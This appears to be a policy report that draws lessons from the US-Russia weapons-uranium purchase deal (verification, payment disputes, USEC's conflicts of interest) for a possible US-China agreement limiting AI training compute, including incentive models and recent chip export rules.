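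A compute agreement would need a routine for false alarms, something like the one that passed copying errors to the next team. In the earlier example, honest mistakes caused about 110 failed checks a year, far too many for diplomats to handle. Technicians could repeat the check and correct the logs. If they could not resolve a failure, the two states could set it aside without an accusation, as the Americans did with the cylinder. The disputed chip-hours would count towards the site's allowance of unexplained computing, and diplomats would get involved only if the site used up its allowance. The allowance would have to be too small for a dangerous training run, because a cheat could deliberately use all of it.

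### Whether limits should start before monitoring is ready

The argument over whether verification should come before disarmament dates from the start of nuclear arms control. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy and offered to give up its existing bombs once an adequate system of control was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned first and verification later. Hafemeister lists this disagreement and the Soviet demand for a veto over punishments among the differences that caused the plan to fail.

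The uranium deal shows that it can be right to start an agreement before monitoring is in place. This was safe because an early violation would have done little lasting damage. If Russia had shipped ordinary LEU in 1995, the United States would have paid for fuel it could use, and Russia would have kept HEU it already had. Secret training before monitoring begins would do more lasting damage, because the state could keep using the resulting model afterward.

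The first BDMS took 28 months. In Gan's illustrative model, the stock of chips would grow about 25-fold in that time, and the pause would fail after 19 months. States in a hurry might work faster than the Russian regulator did, but if they take anywhere near as long, a government that insists on complete monitoring before a limit may never get the limit.

Starting in stages would avoid some of this dilemma. States could begin with promises that need no new devices, such as registering chips and admitting inspectors to count them. The MIRI draft gives countries 120 days to move their chips into declared sites, which looks more achievable than any schedule for installing foreign equipment. Limits on training could start at the high level discussed earlier, which is easier to verify, and tighten as better instruments pass certification. But each tightening would give the side that is ahead another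 chance to stall, as happened with the second and third blending plants. Setting the dates and levels in advance would make stalling easier to see but couldn't prevent it.

States could also keep computing records so that inspectors could check unmonitored work later. The uranium negotiators did not have this option, and nobody can now check where the unmonitored LEU of 1995 came from, because the material has been burned. If operators stored their records from the first day and gave the other side the hashes, inspectors could test samples from the gap once a checking facility existed, even years later. A state that falsified its records during the gap would therefore risk being caught.

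Stored records would not reveal jobs that an operator left out of them before the taps were in place. They would narrow the gap for declared data centres but would not help with hidden ones.

The rules would also need a body that can change them quickly. The Transparency Review Committee met six times between September 1994 and November 1997, about once every seven and a half months. That was adequate for plants that used the same process for twenty years. In Gan's model, the number of chips would more than double between meetings that far apart.

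## How payment drove the uranium deal and repeatedly halted it

Monitors could check that Russia was diluting its weapons uranium, but Russia diluted it because USEC, the American buyer, paid for the fuel. Disagreements over payment caused most of the interruptions.

### Two prices for one kilogram of fuel

A power company that needs reactor fuel usually buys natural uranium from a mining company, which delivers it to an enrichment plant, and pays the plant separately for the enrichment work. The Russian contract followed this custom. It priced LEU as though it had been made from natural uranium, with one price for the enrichment and another for the natural uranium component.

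Thomas Neff, who had proposed the deal, gives the starting prices in the Arms Control Association's *Privatizing U.S. National Security* (1998) as $82.10 per SWU and $28.50 per kilogram of natural uranium. With the tails of 0.3 percent assumed earlier, a kilogram of 4.4 percent LEU takes 6.04 SWU and 9.98 kilograms of natural uranium, so its price was

6.04 × $82.10 + 9.98 × $28.50 ≈ $496 + $284 = $780

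Neff gives the same total, of which enrichment made up 64 percent. At constant prices, GAO puts Russia's expected income over twenty years at $12 billion, with $8 billion for enrichment and $4 billion for the uranium.

USEC had to pay for the enrichment within 60 days of a delivery, but it owed nothing for the natural uranium until it used or resold it, which might not happen before 2013. The delay arose because USEC's customers had already sent it their own natural uranium for enrichment. USEC gave them Russian LEU instead and kept their uranium. Russia's remaining third of the price depended on demand for that leftover uranium.

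Viktor Mikhailov, the Russian atomic energy minister, compared the arrangement to a tailor who hands a customer only the lining of a suit, according to the CNDSI Oral History Project's *Interview with Fletcher Newton* (2026). Newton later worked for the Canadian uranium company Cameco and for Tenex's American subsidiary.

Neff had expected USEC to use up the leftover uranium by "overfeeding" its plants, which means making the same fuel from more uranium and less enrichment work. If a plant raises the uranium-235 content of its waste, or tails, from 0.3 to 0.4 percent, each kilogram of 4.4 percent LEU takes 2.9 kilograms more uranium, worth $82 at the contract price, and 0.93 SWU less. Neff's *Decision Time for the HEU Deal* (2001) puts the electricity use of USEC's old plants at about 2,500 kilowatt-hours per SWU, so overfeeding would have saved about 2,300 kilowatt-hours per kilogram of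 LEU. That saves money only if electricity costs more than about 3.5 cents a kilowatt-hour, and according to GAO, USEC was buying power from the Energy Department for less than 2 cents. This supports Neff's complaint that cheap government power removed the incentive to use the uranium.

### What each side got for the money

The enrichment payments kept Russia's nuclear industry going. Jeffrey Hughes, a former US Energy Department adviser, says in an interview he conducted for the CNDSI Oral History Project that they basically became the atomic ministry's budget. Income from the natural uranium was supposed to go to the finance ministry. Pavlov and Rybachenkov say the deal supplied almost 3 percent of federal revenue in 1999, the year after Russia's financial crisis. Their preliminary estimate of Russia's total revenue from the deal is as high as $17 billion, about $13 billion of which went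 directly to the treasury. Some of the money went to reactor safety, converting arms factories and cleaning up contaminated land, mostly in the Urals.

The United States got weapons uranium out of a country where many people feared it would be stolen, and the payments reached the closed cities where workers knew how to build bombs. The United States also got fuel that generated about a tenth of its electricity.

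The sale also helped to disarm Ukraine. Timbie writes that the United States held back the sales contract until it, Russia and Ukraine had agreed what would happen to the warheads the Soviet Union had left in Ukraine. Ukraine wanted compensation for the uranium in 1,900 of them. The United States advanced Russia $160 million to send Ukraine reactor fuel, and Russia repaid the advance in later deliveries.

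### Why nobody bought the uranium

American trade law impeded sales of the leftover uranium before deliveries had begun. In 1991 the Soviet atomic ministry, short of cash, sold uranium in the United States at prices sometimes 70 percent below American ones, and its market share rose from zero to more than 15 percent. That November, American mining companies and the enrichment workers' union filed an anti-dumping complaint. By June 1992 the Commerce Department required a deposit of 116 percent of the value of any uranium imported from Russia, which in practice stopped the trade.

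That October, Russia and the Commerce Department signed a Suspension Agreement, which replaced the deposit with quotas. It put no limit on imports of the enrichment component of LEU made from weapons uranium, but set the quota for natural uranium at zero while the market price was below $13 a pound, and the price stayed below that. In 1994 the two sides tried letting Russia sell uranium jointly with American producers, but few such sales took place.

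In April 1996 Congress passed the USEC Privatization Act, which authorised the sale of USEC to private investors and changed who owned the leftover uranium. Until then USEC had owed Russia up to $4 billion for that uranium, a debt that would have put off buyers. Under the act, the Energy Department took over the leftover uranium from 1995 and 1996, and USEC paid Russia about $157 million for it. From 1997, Russia would own the leftover uranium and have to sell it.

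The act also gave Russia a new sales quota, which started at zero in 1997 and rose from about 4 percent of the American market in 1998 to 37 percent in 2009. American reactors used about 17,000 tons of natural uranium a year, so the 1998 quota allowed sales of some 700 tons, but that year's deliveries left Russia with about 5,800 tons to sell. The European Union also restricted Russian uranium, and Japan was reluctant to buy it because of a territorial dispute.

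Russian law turned this unsold stock into a reason to stop the shipments. Under a rule meant to prevent theft of state property, Russia could not export the LEU without a contract for payment within 180 days. USEC's contract covered only the enrichment. Three of the five delivery stoppages between 1995 and 2000 happened because Tenex, the Russian seller, could not sell the natural uranium. GAO reports that shipments stopped for much of 1997 and again from late 1998 into early 1999. (Pavlov and Rybachenkov put the restart in August 1999.)

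| Year | HEU due under the amended contract (tons) | HEU blended (tons) | Paid by USEC for enrichment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1995 | 10 | 6.1 | $92 million |
| 1996 | 12 | 12.0 | $182 million |
| 1997 | 18 | 13.4 | $206 million |
| 1998 | 24 | 19.1 | $300 million |
| 1999 | 30 | 24.3 | $381 million |
| Total | 94 | 74.8 | $1,161 million |

By the end of 1999, Russia was about 19 tons of HEU behind schedule. Equipment trouble in 1995 caused 3.9 tons of the shortfall, and GAO attributes the rest to the stoppages. But the two sides had raised the targets since 1994, and Russia was still well ahead of the 50 tons that the original contract required by the end of 1999.

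### The rescue of 1998 and 1999

Large trading and mining companies were the obvious buyers for the uranium because they could store it until the quotas grew. In June 1998 Cameco, the French company Cogema and the German company Nukem reached a preliminary agreement with Russia to buy most of it for ten years. The plan made sense only if they expected the uranium's price to rise at least as fast as interest built up on the money they spent.

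Within a month the agreement had collapsed because of USEC's privatisation. The Energy Department had been transferring its own uranium to the company, which increased what investors would pay for USEC. The transfers totalled nearly 73 million pounds, almost as much uranium as Russia's deliveries contained from 1995 to October 2000. Bidders learned of the stock that spring, and USEC announced in its prospectus that it planned to sell most of the uranium by 2005. Market analysts cut their forecasts of uranium prices by up to 40 percent.

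That autumn, Neff estimated that uranium with a market price of about $25 a kilogram was worth about $15 to a company that had to hold it for years. The Russian government had set a minimum price of $29. On the 9,000 tons Russia would have to sell each year, the $14 gap came to about $126 million.

Neff had warned the State Department and the National Security Council in May. On 26 June Senator Pete Domenici, who had helped write the privatisation act, told the president's national security adviser that USEC's sales could reduce Russia's incentive to continue the deal. The Treasury filed the prospectus three days later, and the government sold USEC on 28 July for about $1.9 billion. At a summit in Moscow on 2 September, President Yeltsin told President Clinton that he was about to announce the end of the uranium deal. Clinton talked him out of it by promising a solution.

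Congress provided $325 million in October 1998 for the Energy Department to buy the natural uranium from the 1997 and 1998 deliveries, on condition that Russia found a long-term arrangement for the rest. Under the resulting package, signed in March 1999, the department would stockpile the 28 million pounds it bought and 30 million pounds of its own, keeping both off the market for ten years. The three Western companies got an option to buy most of the later uranium, without having to commit in advance, and Russia could take home whatever they declined. Those exports needed a legal device from the State Department because they normally required a nuclear cooperation agreement, which Washington would not sign while Russia was building a reactor in Iran.

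The package did not work immediately because the market price stayed below Russia's minimum. The companies bought very little, and Russia had to pay to ship most of the uranium home. In late 2000 American officials told GAO that Russia might halt deliveries again. Prices then recovered, and by 2002 the companies had committed to buying most of their share through 2013. In 2003 Russia decided to keep the returned uranium for making blendstock, and the governments had to step in again to protect American power companies that had already contracted for some of the Russian supply.

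### Faulty cylinders and an unpaid creditor

The other two stoppages were unrelated to natural uranium. In August 1999 the empty cylinders USEC was sending to Russia were found not to meet industry specifications. The manufacturer corrected the defect, and USEC says that enough cylinders were in Russia by the end of November to finish the year's deliveries. The Russian atomic minister blamed USEC for the delay, and USEC blamed Tenex. The last of the 1999 shipments arrived in February 2000.

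The lawsuit by Noga, a Swiss trading company, was more dangerous. Noga had agreed in 1991 to supply Russia with consumer goods in exchange for oil. It claimed that Russia had not kept its side of the deal, and won an award from a Swedish arbitration court. In January 2000 Noga sued in New York, where USEC's payments passed through banks, and in Kentucky, where Russia's uranium was stored. Tenex stopped shipping in May because it feared that Noga would seize the payments and the uranium.

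On 21 June Clinton signed an executive order that declared a national emergency over the risk of nuclear proliferation and put Russian assets connected with the deal out of creditors' reach. From then on, every payment to Russia under the deal needed a Treasury licence. Deliveries soon resumed. (Noga had more success against Russian property in France.)

### A buyer with a rival business

USEC bought the Russian fuel and also ran the two American enrichment plants. The plants were most efficient when together they produced about 13 million SWU a year, and USEC sold 11 to 13 million. Once Russia was delivering 5.5 million, the plants had to run far below capacity, which raised their unit costs. Falkenrath (1996) called USEC's conflict of interest as sole American agent a more fundamental problem than the trade restrictions. In the Arms Control Association article, Neff estimated that USEC's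 profits would roughly triple if the deal collapsed.

USEC was putting its own plants first even while the government owned it. In July 1996 Russia offered to dilute 18 tons of HEU in 1997. USEC said it could take only 12, then asked American officials to approve that amount without telling them about the Russian offer. Under government pressure, the contract was raised to 18 tons. Russia delivered 13.4 tons in 1997. Neff blames USEC for the shortfall, but according to GAO, Russia had stopped shipping because of the unsold uranium.

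After privatisation, USEC also had to satisfy shareholders. In September 1999 it told the government it would consider resigning unless it received $200 million over two years. Under a five-year contract, the price it paid Russia rose with inflation while market prices for enrichment fell. USEC said its margin on Russian fuel through 2001 would be more than $300 million below what it had expected at privatisation.

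USEC was complaining about smaller profits, since it still made money on the Russian fuel. It was selling under old contracts at high prices, and Neff puts its profit until 2000 at about $30 per SWU, which would come to roughly $134 million on the 1999 deliveries. Part of that profit came from the government's advances to Russia, which Russia repaid through discounts to the newly private company. Energy Secretary Bill Richardson replied that the true need "may be much lower, or zero". Officials interviewed other companies that could take over, and in December USEC decided to stay without the money, saying it would lose more by giving up the role.

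The U.S. government had no written plan for replacing USEC. A May 1998 executive order directed an interagency committee to prepare procedures for appointing another agent, but GAO found that the committee had none in 1999 and still had none a year later. The committee also kept no minutes. A National Security Council official said a plan was unnecessary because USEC was unlikely to resign, though USEC had recently threatened to do so.

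The Energy Department had a better defence. A 1997 memorandum required USEC, if it resigned, to keep buying through the following calendar year, so the government would have had more than a year to find a successor. The memorandum also let the government appoint other agents. That right probably did more to persuade USEC than a written plan would have, though a plan would have mattered if the company had suddenly failed.

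In 2002 the two companies agreed to set the enrichment price at a three-year average of market prices, minus a discount, and to review the formula if Russia looked likely to receive less than $7.5 billion for enrichment by 2013. Neff had objected to an earlier version because USEC would pay Russia about $73 per SWU for work that it could resell at $105. Because of the averaging, Russia would benefit from higher prices only after a delay. Russia's total income exceeded the original estimate by several billion dollars, so the formula was presumably acceptable to Russia once prices rose.

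### Opposition in both countries

The costs of the deal fell on a small group of Americans. Between 1995 and 1999, American uranium production fell from 6 million to 4.6 million pounds, and industry employment fell by 24 percent. The only American plant that converted uranium oxide into the gas needed for enrichment processed a quarter less in 1999 than in 1998. USEC closed its Ohio enrichment plant in 2001, after which the Russian supply was hard to replace. The Energy Department planned to spend $630 million, partly to keep the Ohio plant ready to restart.

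Mining officials told GAO that USEC's sales of its government uranium, as well as the Russian LEU, were a major cause of their trouble, because the market already had too much uranium. USEC produced a letter from another mining official who blamed cheap foreign mines. In its annual reports, the government found no serious harm to the industry in 1998 and 1999 but found some in 2000. GAO could not tell what analysis supported the earlier conclusions.

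Critics in Russia objected that the country was selling its uranium too cheaply. Newspapers quoted analysts who said the price was a tenth of what it should have been and that the sale weakened national defence. In 1999 Alexey Mitrofanov, a nationalist who chaired the Duma's committee on geopolitics, held a hearing on whether Russia should withdraw from the deal. Rybachenkov, who spoke for the foreign ministry, replied that Russia would keep plenty of HEU, that the price reflected the world market when the contract was signed, and that the nuclear industry needed the money. Pavlov and Rybachenkov add that a buyer willing to pay more might have been someone like Saddam Hussein, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty barred Russia from selling to him. The Duma rejected withdrawal.

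The contract prices do not support the claim about a tenth. At those prices, the 193 SWU and 218 kilograms of feed needed to make a kilogram of 90 percent HEU would have cost about $22,000, and Russia's sales came to about $23,700 for each kilogram of HEU it diluted. The critics could have made a better argument based on the blendstock. Timbie notes that making it took about 4 million SWU a year, while Russia sold 5.5 million. If Russia had valued that work at the contract price, it would have been left with about $12,700 per kilogram of HEU, or 58 percent of the replacement cost. The work probably cost Russia much less than the contract price, because its centrifuges would otherwise have had few customers.

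### Whether commerce sustained the deal

Pavlov and Rybachenkov conclude that states can overcome their differences "if political interest is accompanied by economic benefit". Good evidence supports this. Russia resumed shipping after every stoppage, and the deal outlasted a financial crisis and several changes of government. The United States spent about $480 million of public money on the leftover uranium, less than 3 percent of what Russia eventually earned, and customers paid for nearly everything else. The plutonium agreement, which had no paying customer, collapsed.

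Timbie's account instead supports the view that the deal survived because of "continuous intervention" by the two governments. Only Congress could provide the $325 million, and only the president could protect the payments from Noga. Newton, who spent his career in the industry, also doubts that private companies could have managed alone, since each saw only its own part. Hughes (2025), in *Megatons Into Megawatts*, allows for both views. He says the parties carried out the deal mainly by commercial means, though problems in the United States, Russia and the markets repeatedly put it at risk.

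Much of the government intervention that rescued the deal in 1998 and 1999 repaired damage that Washington had done. American trade rules kept the natural uranium off the market, the Energy Department gave USEC the uranium stock that wrecked the June 1998 agreement, and the government sold its only agent to private investors. The uranium sale gave both countries a reason to resume talks, but it could not settle disputes by itself while prices were fixed and there was only one authorised buyer. None of these accounts describes another stoppage after 2000, which suggests that the trade needed less government help once the contract followed market prices and the leftover uranium had an outlet.

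### The end of the deal and the 2024 ban

Some Americans wanted Russia to continue after the first 500 tons. Timbie suggested aiming for another 500, and *How Much More Bomb Uranium Will Russia Blend Down?* (Zarate, 2008) describes legislation from Domenici that offered Russia commercial incentives to keep diluting HEU after 2013. Russia declined. Executives of Rosatom, the state company that had replaced the atomic ministry, said Russia would need its remaining surplus HEU for its own nuclear industry.

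Russia also gained an easier product to sell in the United States, its ordinary LEU. Anti-dumping limits had kept this uranium out of the American market, so Russia could enter only by diluting weapons uranium. In February 2008 the two governments amended the Suspension Agreement to let Russia supply up to 20 percent of American demand from 2014 to 2020. Tenex could now sign contracts directly with power companies, and by January 2013 these were worth about $6 billion. The amendment protected American power companies from a sudden shortage, but it also removed one of Russia's commercial reasons to dilute more HEU. Russia continued to sell uranium to the United States after 2013, but no longer from weapons.

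USEC did not benefit from the change. Taxpayers for Common Sense (2013), an American budget watchdog, reported in October that the company risked being delisted from the New York Stock Exchange and lacked the cash to repay its investors if that happened. USEC closed its last enrichment plant that year and soon went bankrupt. In 2023, Russia still supplied 27 percent of the enriched uranium for American reactors.

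After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Congress banned imports of Russian LEU in a law that President Biden signed on 13 May 2024. The ban runs to the end of 2040, but the Energy Department can grant waivers until the start of 2028 for reactors that have no other source. In November 2024 Russia imposed its own restrictions on uranium exports to the United States.

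## What could reward states for keeping a compute agreement

Russia had more weapons uranium than it needed, and the 500 tons it sold as reactor fuel brought in about $17 billion over twenty years. AI chips, by contrast, are scarce, and their owners expect to gain a great deal from using them freely. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that TSMC's chief executive said the company's most advanced capacity was about three times short of demand. By January 2026, SK Hynix, the largest maker of high-bandwidth memory, had already sold its output for the whole year.

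Chip sales also bring in more money than the uranium did. Russia's uranium income averaged $850 million a year. In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). That is almost three years' worth of uranium income in one quarter, from sales to one country of chips at least a generation behind Nvidia's best.

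Governments may also want compute for reasons that no payment could offset. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a belief among strategic planners that the first country to build artificial general intelligence will begin a "hundred-year dynasty". Artificial general intelligence means AI that matches people at every intellectual task. A government that held this belief would not give up its chance to be first for any sum a rival could afford.

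### How monitoring changes the price

The size of the reward needed depends on how likely a cheat is to get caught. Suppose a state would gain G from cheating undetected. By complying, it keeps the rewards still to come, worth R, and the benefit of its rival's restraint, worth L. If it cheats, it loses both and gains nothing with probability p, the chance that the rival finds out in time. Otherwise it keeps both and gains G as well. Compliance is then the better choice when

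R + L > G × (1 − p) / p

If G is $1 trillion (an invented figure) and the chance of detection is 50 percent, R and L together must exceed $1 trillion. At 90 percent the requirement falls to $111 billion, and at 99 percent to about $10 billion, which is less than Russia earned from the uranium. So a payment on the scale of the uranium deal would matter only if the monitoring were very good. The model ignores domestic politics and assumes that leaders can put a value on G, R and L, so it shows only how monitoring and rewards trade off.

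R, the reward a state still stands to lose, also shrinks with each payment. Fifteen years into a twenty-year schedule of equal payments, only a quarter of the money is left to lose, while the gain from cheating may be as large as ever. This was not much of a problem with Russia, which would have gained little by cheating and had signed new fuel contracts for the years after 2013. Rewards in a compute agreement would have to continue for as long as the limits did.

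### What the states could offer

A reward gives its provider leverage only if the provider can stop it after a breach. How much the violator would then lose varies widely.

| Reward | How it could arrive in stages | What the violator would lose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chip sales | Batches of chips | Later batches only |
| Cloud computing | Rented chip time, month by month | All of it, at once |
| Use of advanced models | Access over the internet | All of it, unless it had received the weights |
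| Safety research | Papers, tools and joint tests | Future work only |
| Purchase of older chips | Payment for each batch retired | Later payments only |
| The rival's restraint | Each further month of the limit | The whole limit |

The United States has already sold chips to China as trade policy, without asking for limits on AI in return. Using chips to reward such limits has a drawback, because a violator needs them, much as if the United States had paid Russia in centrifuges. CNAS estimated that the January 2026 rules would let China buy the equivalent of almost 900,000 H200s. If the United States delivered that many in six equal batches and stopped after the fourth because of a breach, China would keep 600,000. At half speed, these could perform 10^24 operations, the limit in MIRI's draft agreement, in about half an hour. This reward would be safe only if the chips went straight into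 monitored sites.

Renting out computing avoids this problem. Tang and Tran (2026) note in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, that cloud companies already meter usage for billing and could in principle cut off a customer in real time. But a customer could split a large job among many small accounts. Experts consulted for the memo said that if a job could run across about ten clusters, the threshold for scrutiny might have to be ten times lower, which would expose more researchers and startups to monitoring.

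The United States and China would probably not trust each other's servers with their most important work. MIRI's draft suggests offering access to AI infrastructure, along with security, to other countries that the two want to bring into the agreement. These incentives seem better suited to those countries than to the United States or China.

Access to models is a similarly limited reward, because both countries have strong models of their own. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the paper that contains MIRI's draft, cites earlier proposals for a joint global AI project, which might give its members a shared claim to the best models. The paper mentions a globally monitored project only as a possible condition for lifting the agreement's limits, so states in the agreement would wait a long time for that reward.

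Shared safety research has some official support. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Xi urged the two countries to deal with AI's security risks together, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). But sharing this research would give a state little leverage over a rival. An accident in the rival's country could harm the state too, so it would have reason to keep sharing safety methods even if the rival had cheated.

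Buying and retiring chips would resemble the uranium deal most closely, since one side would pay for each batch that inspectors saw destroyed. This idea is the report's own analysis. MIRI's researchers considered decommissioning existing chips and the factories that make them, but did not discuss payment. They thought a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild, but chose a plan that keeps the chips so that people could go on using today's models.

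MIRI's paper gives a 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, so a million new ones would cost about $31 billion. That is nearly twice the total paid for the uranium, and it would cover about 5 percent of the world's advanced AI chips. Used chips would be cheaper, but power companies paid for nearly all of the uranium because they needed the fuel, and destroyed chips would have no such buyers. The buyer could recover some of the cost by running the chips at an inspected site that only served existing models. The sellers could spend the money on newer chips, so buying old ones would achieve little unless the agreement also limited production. Since the United States and China would both be retiring chips, each government would be more likely to compensate its own companies than to pay the other.

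The last reward in the table, the rival's restraint, requires no funding and lasts as long as the agreement does. But withdrawing it ends the agreement for both sides, so it is a poor response to a small breach. If the agreement also included smaller rewards, states could suspend those first.

Those smaller rewards need not involve AI. The two governments are discussing tariff cuts on about $30 billion of each other's non-strategic goods. If tariffs on one country's $30 billion fell by ten percentage points (an assumed figure), its exporters and their customers would save $3 billion a year, more than three times Russia's average annual uranium income. Cheaper goods would not directly add to anyone's computing power. But the trade truce lasts only until 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*), whereas the uranium contract ran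 for twenty years.

### American chip policy as a test

Recent American policy suggests that access to chips might be an unreliable reward. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, and in May the Trump administration said it would not enforce it. On 13 January 2026 the Trump administration began to consider licences for selling H200s to China case by case. The next day it imposed a 25 percent tariff on these chips, which had to pass through the United States for testing on their way to China. The January 2026 rule capped sales to China at half the number of each chip sold for use in the United States. CNAS called the rule a statement of current policy, because the administration could change it or approve exports above the cap at any time.

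China accepted little of what it was offered. Its customs officials reportedly told agents that H200s could not enter, and Tang and Tran cite reports that Beijing made some approvals conditional on also buying Chinese chips. In November, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) disclosed requests to sell China 3.4 million AI chips, of which the Commerce Department had approved more than 879,000. Yet about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Nvidia then stopped shipping them without explaining why. A country that builds its AI industry on a rival's chips becomes dependent on that rival, and Russia never had a comparable reason to refuse dollars for its uranium.

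A new American rule on remote access to chips took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that provide significant computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the threshold equals about 750 H100s. By the calculation used earlier for MIRI's draft, these would take about fifteen days to perform 10^24 operations.

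The rule also requires licences for shipments to five more countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, with an exception for companies based in the United States. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

A reward that changes for unrelated reasons gives a state little incentive to keep an agreement. China had not broken any agreement on AI when the United States issued its rule on remote access to AI chips. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the rule as the first policy response to the scandal that led Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to resign. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives the official reason, which is that companies could avoid export controls by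 renting chips in third countries. Under either explanation, China could not have kept its access by honouring a limit on AI.

The effects came quickly. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, cites reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. Data centre operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their chips, and banks had put loans for such data centres on hold. A government can thus restrict rented computing within weeks, even abroad, though companies in third countries bear much of the cost.

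The same article estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China anyway. At about one kilowatt per H100, that would be 1.5 million H100s, or fewer if the chips are newer models that draw more power. The estimate is uncertain, partly because the trade statistics the firm publishes as evidence also include ordinary servers. If it is roughly right, withholding legal sales would be a much weaker punishment than the official figures suggest.

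Congress may soon make the policy harder to change. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding stricter chip limits to the annual defence bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). The main measure would bar sales to China of chips comparable to Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). This would make the policy somewhat more stable, but it would also prevent a president from offering those chips in a negotiation.

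Tight controls could still be useful to negotiators later, because the uranium deal also relied on a closed market. American trade limits left diluted weapons uranium as Russia's main way to sell its enrichment work in the United States. Washington could similarly let Chinese buyers have advanced chips only for inspected sites. This would work only while China wanted American chips. CNAS estimated that Chinese factories would make the equivalent of 390,000 H200s in 2026. If output doubled every year (an assumed rate), production in 2028 alone would exceed the 900,000 on offer. Tang and Tran warn that each new condition on sales may shorten China's dependence on American technology. Treasury Secretary Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are probably many years behind, which would make the leverage last longer.

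### Who would act as executive agent

The uranium deal relied on companies to carry it out, and USEC's interest in its own plants repeatedly interfered with the sale. The obvious candidates to carry out a compute agreement also have conflicts of interest.

Chipmakers would gladly supply chips as a reward, but they would lose money under almost any limit on compute. The American decision to allow H200 sales followed months of lobbying by Nvidia's Huang. Mills (2026), in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*, reports that both companies lobbied to soften the chip limits in the defence bill. The House committee also alleges that Nvidia asked to sell through intermediaries that may have been fronts for smuggling. That is a politician's allegation, but a chipmaker that earns money from every sale should not certify where the chips went.

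Cloud companies hold better records because they bill by usage, and they can stop a service at once. But they lose revenue when they cut off a customer, and they answer to their own governments. CNAS considers it unrealistic to expect a company such as Alibaba to screen and report customers against the Communist Party's wishes, because Chinese law requires companies to assist the military and security services. Chinese officials could raise a similar objection to American companies, because Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have Pentagon contracts worth $800 million in total.

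AI developers' position is harder to predict. In July 2026, leading figures from all the major developers asked the US government to support work on tools for pacing AI development, according to Amodo, an engineering firm that builds such tools. A mutual limit would spare developers some of the cost of competing with one another and might protect the leaders from newer competitors. They could therefore sincerely support a limit and still lobby over where to set it, as the disagreement between OpenAI and Anthropic over perplexity suggests they would. Firms like Amodo would profit from a lasting agreement, but they have a reason to exaggerate how ready their equipment is.

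USEC's record suggests separating delivery from payment. Companies could deliver the chips or computing time under contract, while a public body held the payments and released them only after inspectors confirmed compliance. Appointing several agents from the start, with written rules for replacing them, would make it harder for any of them to demand money for staying, as USEC did in 1999.

### Whether fear could be enough

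MIRI's researchers think a shared fear of human extinction could replace payment. They argue that even a 10 percent chance of it should persuade governments to stop, and their draft offers the United States and China no material reward apart from each other's restraint. Arms control provides some support for this view. The 1987 missile treaty let American and Soviet inspectors stay at the gate of one of the other country's missile plants for years, and neither side paid the other for its cooperation. The uranium deal was an exception because it included a commercial contract.

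The missile treaty worked partly because both governments already feared the same weapons. MIRI's researchers concede that in mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough about superintelligence to halt its development. They have since agreed on an AI safety channel and on human involvement in military decisions, but neither promise requires much of them or lets foreign inspectors into data centres. Bessent's statement that competition over AI will not affect the promise on military decisions is therefore easy to believe. In Shenzhen, Trump also opposed global AI rules.

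The uranium record is the best evidence for the opposite view, that states accept intrusive monitoring only for material gain. Russia agreed to stronger monitoring alongside a $100 million advance, and the plutonium agreement, which had no paying customer, collapsed. But the advance bought access to work Russia was already doing. Paying for such access is much easier than paying a state to give up a strategic advantage.

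The evidence seems to suggest that fear would have to persuade governments to accept a limit on compute, while money could make the inspections easier to accept. No plausible payment would persuade a government to give up a technology it expected to be decisive over the next century, so the decision to accept a limit would have to come from fear of an AI race. In the uranium case, the United States paid the Ural plant to analyse its samples and covered the cost of certifying the instruments at the blend points. A compute agreement could likewise pay data centres for the hours their chips lose to memory wipes and repeated computations.
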